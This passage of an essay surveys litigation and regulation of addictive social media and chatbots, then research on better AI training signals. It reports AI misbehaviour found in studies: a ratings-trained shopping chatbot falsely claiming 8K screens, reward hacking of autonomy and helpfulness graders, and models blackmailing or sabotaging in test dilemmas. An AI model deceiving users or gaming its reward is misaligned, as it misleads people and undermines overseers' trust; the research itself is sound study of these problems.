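The wrong in the Los Angeles case was that the companies injured one person by designing their services to be addictive. The sum is trivial for them, but EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) reports thousands of similar lawsuits from individuals and school districts.

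Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta a terrible company but warns people who welcomed the verdicts to think about what they are cheering for. One difficulty is that design and content are hard to separate. An endless feed of dull posts wouldn't hook anyone, so holding a company liable for the feed may in practice penalise it for what people post there.

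The largest case, which more than two dozen states brought against Meta in 2023, ended in a settlement. The trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Spread evenly, the full amount would be less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. The deal needed the court's approval.

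The states alleged that Meta had built features that drove compulsive use by children and teenagers, misled families about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, emphasised the alleged deception. In a statement that Ortutay quotes, he said that Meta had "intentionally deceived the public" about harmful features.

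Several terms of the settlement would affect how Meta gets and uses reactions. By default, users under 18 would be limited to two hours a day, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either limit. Meta would stop showing them how many likes a post has, which would remove one of the numbers behind what Nguyen calls value capture. They could also choose a feed that doesn't use personal data to hold their attention, though it would not be the default. An independent auditor would check Meta's compliance and could report concerns to the states.

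If other social media companies accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night-time block grows to nine hours. This clause addresses the problem Akerlof and Shiller describe, in which a company that restrains itself loses customers to one that doesn't. Meta's chief legal officer, C. J. Mahoney, called on TikTok and YouTube to join, saying the arrangement "will only work if all our peers join us", according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). He is probably right that teenagers would otherwise switch apps, though he has a commercial interest in saying so.

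The settlement leaves adults' feeds alone. EPIC, a privacy group, adds that it does too little about the data practices behind the harm.

In November 2025, Meta also sued California's attorney general over a state law that bars companies from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent (Meta, 2025). Personalised ranking for a minor without that consent breaks the law, and the state need not prove that it harmed anyone. Technology companies argue that choosing and ordering posts is speech protected by the First Amendment.

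### European action on addictive design

European regulators rely on the Digital Services Act, which makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommendations could harm users' physical and mental well-being (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). A breach of this duty is a failure of care by the company, so the Commission doesn't have to identify an injured user. The duty covers adults as well as children.

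The Commission thinks TikTok's constant supply of new videos can put people into "autopilot mode", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). Kleinberg and colleagues describe a similar user, who scrolls on without deciding to. The Commission judged TikTok's time limits too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding for parents, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll, add effective screen-time breaks and change its recommendations.

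TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The maximum fine is 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion in sales it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

In July, the EU told Meta to remove "addictive" design features from Facebook and Instagram, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). Meta could be fined up to $12 billion if it doesn't disable autoplay and infinite scroll, according to Stanciuc's *EU* (2026). In November, the Commission made further findings about TikTok's "rabbit hole effect", in which recommendations risk exposing children and vulnerable people to harmful material. TikTok rejected those findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit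 hole effect'* (2026).

The EU's AI Act, a separate law, comes closer to the philosophical objections because it treats damage to people's ability to choose as part of the wrong. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty, where significant harm is likely. An ordinary flattering chatbot would probably escape the ban, because a regulator would have to show both that it interfered with people's choices in one of these ways and that significant harm was likely.

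### Rules for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for responding to talk of suicide or self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep sexually explicit material from them. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

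SB 243 therefore addresses deception about what the user is talking to, neglect of people in crisis, and exposure of children to sexual material. It does not prohibit training a chatbot to earn approval or prolong conversations. An early draft would have required operators to prevent unpredictable rewards, like those of slot machines, that encourage more use, but legislators removed that provision. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also concentrates on suicide and on reminders that the user is talking to an AI, although its three-hourly reminders go to adults as well as children.

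Cheng and colleagues found that flattery works about as well when people know it comes from an AI, which gives reason to doubt that such disclosures can do much.

In 2025, California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably prioritize validating them over accuracy or their safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, writing that such broad restrictions might unintentionally stop minors from using these products at all.

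## Can better ways of asking repair the signal?

Most of these laws leave companies free to choose what they train a chatbot on. A company that wants better evidence than a thumbs-up can ask people later or ask different people. It can also train towards something other than approval. Results so far are encouraging for simple choices with clear outcomes, but there is much less evidence about personal advice.

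### Ratings after the consequences

A shopper who asks a chatbot about televisions usually rates the conversation before the television arrives, so the rating depends on expectations the chatbot has just shaped. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting the rating after the shopper knows how the choice turned out. Waiting for real purchases would take too long, and letting people suffer from bad advice would be unethical, so a language model simulates what the shopper does next and what follows, and the rater sees this outcome before judging the conversation. The simulation may contain mistakes, but it doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by exaggerating.

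In the main experiment, each simulated customer wanted a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, and could buy one of three products or nothing. Only the chatbot could see the products' features. Liang and colleagues scored the result as follows:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product lacked the feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid

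A customer who paid $1,000 when a suitable television cost $800 would therefore score 0.8.

A language model also gave the ratings. When the researchers trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the customers' average score fell below zero. The chatbot told one customer that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did. When the researchers trained it on hindsight ratings, satisfaction and the customers' scores both rose.

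The researchers then had 200 people shop with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Everyone rated the chatbot twice, before and after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, 1–5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
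| Rating after the outcome, 1–5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so a company running an ordinary A/B test would have had no reason to reject the misleading one.

Shopping for one feature is an easy case, because the simulator has the right answer and the customer learns it at once. No simulation can establish whether Maya's sister would have accepted an apology. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages. Hindsight also doesn't help people who never discover a mistake. In the human study, people who didn't buy anything got no new information, so they couldn't penalise a chatbot that had wrongly put them off a good product. Hindsight training barely helped on a general test of sycophancy, lowering the score from 0.685 to 0.667.

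### Crediting one reply for a distant outcome

Companies could instead ask real users weeks later, but they would have to work out which replies had made the difference, which researchers call the credit-assignment problem. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a love interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a fair answer each time, but weeks of such answers can delay an honest look at the situation. If the user eventually regrets the delay, it is hard to say which reply training should discourage.

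One approach is to train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out, then credit each reply with the change in the prediction. Suppose the predicted chance that the user will be glad of the advice starts at 50%, rises to 60% after the first reply and falls to 30% after the second. The user later reports regret, which sets the final value to 0%. The first reply gets +0.1, the second gets −0.3, and the final report adds another −0.3. The total is −0.5, the outcome minus the starting prediction, so an assistant gains nothing overall from replies that only raise the prediction temporarily. This protection depends on collecting the real outcome. If a company rewards the last prediction instead, the assistant can learn to raise the prediction without improving the outcome.

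Outcomes are also noisy, because many other things happen in a month. Suppose better replies raise the share of people who are glad of the advice from 50% to 52%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a company would need nearly 10,000 follow-up answers for each version of the chatbot. About 200 side-by-side choices would be enough to detect a 60–40 preference for one reply over another.

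As a cheaper option, Anderson and colleagues suggest scoring single replies for qualities that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider someone else's perspective. Researchers would still have to show that those qualities lead to better outcomes. Follow-up surveys also raise privacy problems, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Anderson and colleagues would make the surveys optional and use them first for evaluation, then for training if they prove valid. That order makes sense because evaluation needs far fewer answers than training.

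### Approval from people who usually disagree

Asking a wider range of people doesn't help much if the company simply averages their answers. Suppose 100 people from each of two opposed groups judge two replies:

| | Group 1 approves | Group 2 approves | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 95% | 40% | 67.5% | 40% |
| Reply B | 65% | 60% | 62.5% | 60% |

Ten more people approve of A than of B, so A has the higher average approval. B ranks first if replies are ranked by their approval in the group that likes them least. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes this rule, called max-min agreement, as perhaps the simplest form of bridging-based ranking. The project used bridging methods to look for statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could both support.

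The best-known bridging system is Community Notes on X, originally called Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. According to Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the system predicts each rating with the formula

rating = general average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

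The algorithm estimates all these quantities from past ratings, without asking raters about their politics. The fitting procedure penalises the helpfulness term five times as heavily as the viewpoint terms, so it attributes approval to a shared viewpoint wherever it can. A note gets a high helpfulness score only if raters with different viewpoints approve of it. In the 2022 version, a note needed a score of at least 0.40 to appear under the post.

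Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, compared this bridging formula with a rule that selected any note that 84% of raters found helpful. In a survey, notes chosen by the formula made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. But Twitter had also used that survey to choose among its candidate formulas, so the 41% was probably partly luck. In a later survey of 15,935 people, the reduction was 26%. In live tests, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the tweets.

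The wording of the question also mattered. When people rated how accurate the tweet was, the notes had no significant effect. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accepted the correction but still called the tweet accurate because they thought it expressed a larger truth.

Bridging could reward vague statements that nobody objects to. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested this with four sets of votes from Pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's statements. Vaguer statements got no more agreement across groups, and in some cases got less. When groups with mixed views discussed a topic and wrote a joint statement, very ambiguous statements did not win over opponents and made supporters less enthusiastic. These results are reassuring, but nobody had optimised the statements for bridging, and a model trained to maximise a bridging score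 might still become bland.

A more basic weakness is that both groups can share a false belief, or one group can reject a true statement. If reply A in the table is correct and B is an evasive compromise, max-min agreement picks the worse answer. Someone also has to decide which divisions between people matter. The person with the most relevant opposing view, such as Maya's sister, may not be among the raters.

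Bridging has had small effects in feeds. One version in Stray and colleagues' experiment replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. This alone did not significantly reduce hostility between the parties, and it reduced time spent on X. Another version, which promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, had no significant effect on hostility either. A version that also demoted insults and outrage reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations, though the difference between these last two versions could be due to chance.

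### Help for raters

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose training language models to write notes that earn high bridging scores. A reward model would predict how raters with different viewpoints would respond, and training would reward notes predicted to appeal to all of them. They warn that the models might learn "helpfulness hacking", writing persuasive notes that are wrong. They also expect some notes to become blandly inoffensive, and suggest rewarding new approaches as well as high scores.

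AI already writes notes for X, but *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that people's ratings still decide which ones appear. In a field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that 13% of AI notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 18% of human notes, and 1.1% reached "not helpful" status, compared with 4.1% of human notes. The AI submitted its notes later, so they received fewer ratings, which makes reaching either status less likely, so the comparison doesn't settle which notes were better. It also measures raters' approval, so it can't rule out helpfulness hacking.

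Li and colleagues suggest a debate to help raters catch persuasive errors. One AI would attack a note by checking its sources and looking for counter-evidence, another would defend it, and the rater would decide which made the better case. This could have helped Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who had only minutes to check a program or a long passage. But Li and colleagues report no test of the idea, and two AI systems trained on similar data may overlook the same error.

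Raters could also discuss a reply before judging it. Someone who has spotted an error can then point it out, which a majority vote doesn't allow. But a confident rater could talk the others into a mistake, and judgements made after a discussion are no longer independent. Giving raters more training and time should also help with answers that are hard to check, though each judgement would cost more. All these methods suit paid raters better than ordinary users, who won't follow a debate before clicking thumbs up or thumbs down.

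### Well-being and autonomy as targets

Better raters still only tell a company which replies people approve of. Anderson and colleagues want a chatbot's optional advice mode to have separate targets for helpfulness, support, truthfulness, honesty about uncertainty and the user's control over their own life. The weight given to each target would depend on the role the user had chosen for the assistant. Psychologists have questionnaires that measure life satisfaction, but these suit studies of many people better than decisions about which reply to reward.

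Sharma and colleagues' measure of disempowerment, which covers beliefs, value judgements and actions, could serve as a target for autonomy. But autonomy can conflict with well-being. An assistant that pressed a reluctant user to exercise daily might improve their health while overriding what they cared about. Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, so an assistant that replaces a user's judgement with its own risks disempowering them, even if it means well.

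An autonomy score would also be easy to game. The AI grader sometimes gave higher scores to replies with phrases such as "but you know best", and a chatbot trained on those scores would probably learn to add them.

Developers can also map the values a model expresses. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) reduces more than 3,000 values found in Claude's replies to four scales, including one from emotional warmth to rigour. Developers could use a scale like this to see that a new model had become warmer and less rigorous, but not to determine which balance is better for users.

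### Training on written principles

A developer can also train a model on a written description of how it should behave. Anthropic does this with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out at length the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of teaching such principles, using older Claude models and fictional dilemmas in which the model could get its way by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

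| Examples added to training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| The model resists similar temptations | 15% |
| The model resists and reasons about its values | 3% |
| The model advises users on their own ethical dilemmas | Close to zero |

The advice examples worked best, although they looked least like the test and used about 1/28 as much text as the largest set of temptation examples. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%. The advice-trained model also did best on a broader audit, whereas training on the temptation examples improved the test score but didn't make the model much better elsewhere.

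In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting the temptation examples with the preference model from Claude's RLHF. This worked even worse than the selection behind the 15% figure. They think the preference model was bad at identifying good behaviour in these situations, which is some evidence that written principles can supply something ratings lack.

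But the dilemmas tested blackmail and sabotage, not flattery. The improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, though that training rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a reward that encourages it to do so. If a company keeps heavily rewarding a model for thumbs-up ratings, a good constitution may not be enough to prevent flattery.

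Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, which showed that some training carries over widely and some hardly at all. But it suggests that Anthropic can't yet reliably predict which training will carry over. For example, a model that has learned to be candid about business plans may still flatter someone about a poem.

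### Who chooses the principles?

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training can adopt different values if they first learn from documents about different principles.

Anthropic's constitution names Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as its lead authors and lists other contributors, including Anthropic staff and several Claude models. Outside reviewers commented on it. Ratings gave users a crude vote, and users lose some of that influence when a company relies more on principles. They gain a public document that they can read and criticise, whereas companies rarely publish the weights they give to ratings. The company still decides whether to act on that criticism.

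The public can help write the principles a model is trained on. In a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them through Pol.is, then trained a model on the results. A company could select such principles by bridging, so that a majority couldn't just outvote everyone else. The company would still decide whom to invite and how to turn short statements into training data. Even a widely supported document would leave gaps, and Anthropic itself says that none can anticipate every value that might come up in millions of conversations.

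### Adding a signal or giving it a veto

Each of these signals misses something, so a company has reason to use several.

| Signal | Most useful for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs and side-by-side choices | Tone, and whether the reply met the request | Errors that the user believes |
| Return visits | Whether people find the product worth using again | Habit, and liking for flattery |
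| Ratings after the outcome | Regret about a choice | Mistakes that nobody discovers |
| Approval across opposed groups | Public disputes | Errors that both groups share |
| Written principles | Conduct that users can't judge or wouldn't penalise | Situations in which the training doesn't carry over |

The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum. Suppose a company scores each new model as 0.7 × approval + 0.3 × honesty, with both measured from 0 to 1. These figures are invented:

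| | Approval | Honesty | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Model 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

Model 2 wins because its popularity makes up for its dishonesty. If the company also refuses to release any model that scores below 0.8 for honesty, Model 2 fails however popular it is. OpenAI has promised a rule of this kind, under which behavioural faults can block a launch. Anderson and colleagues likewise want firm limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation, rather than treating them as more factors to weigh.

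A veto at release has a second advantage if the developers keep its test out of training. A model trained on an honesty score may learn to exploit its faults, but it has no chance to do this with a test it never trained on. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, for example, a filter was more useful for checking finished replies than for cleaning the training data.

Developers can weaken this advantage without meaning to. Suppose a dishonest model has a 10% chance of passing the test by luck. If a company submits ten such models, trained separately, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. Developers who adjust each new model after the last one fails are also slowly training on the test. They can limit both problems by keeping some test questions secret and replacing them often.

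A veto also depends on who can overrule it. In April 2025, OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts against good A/B results, so their judgement was only one input to the decision.
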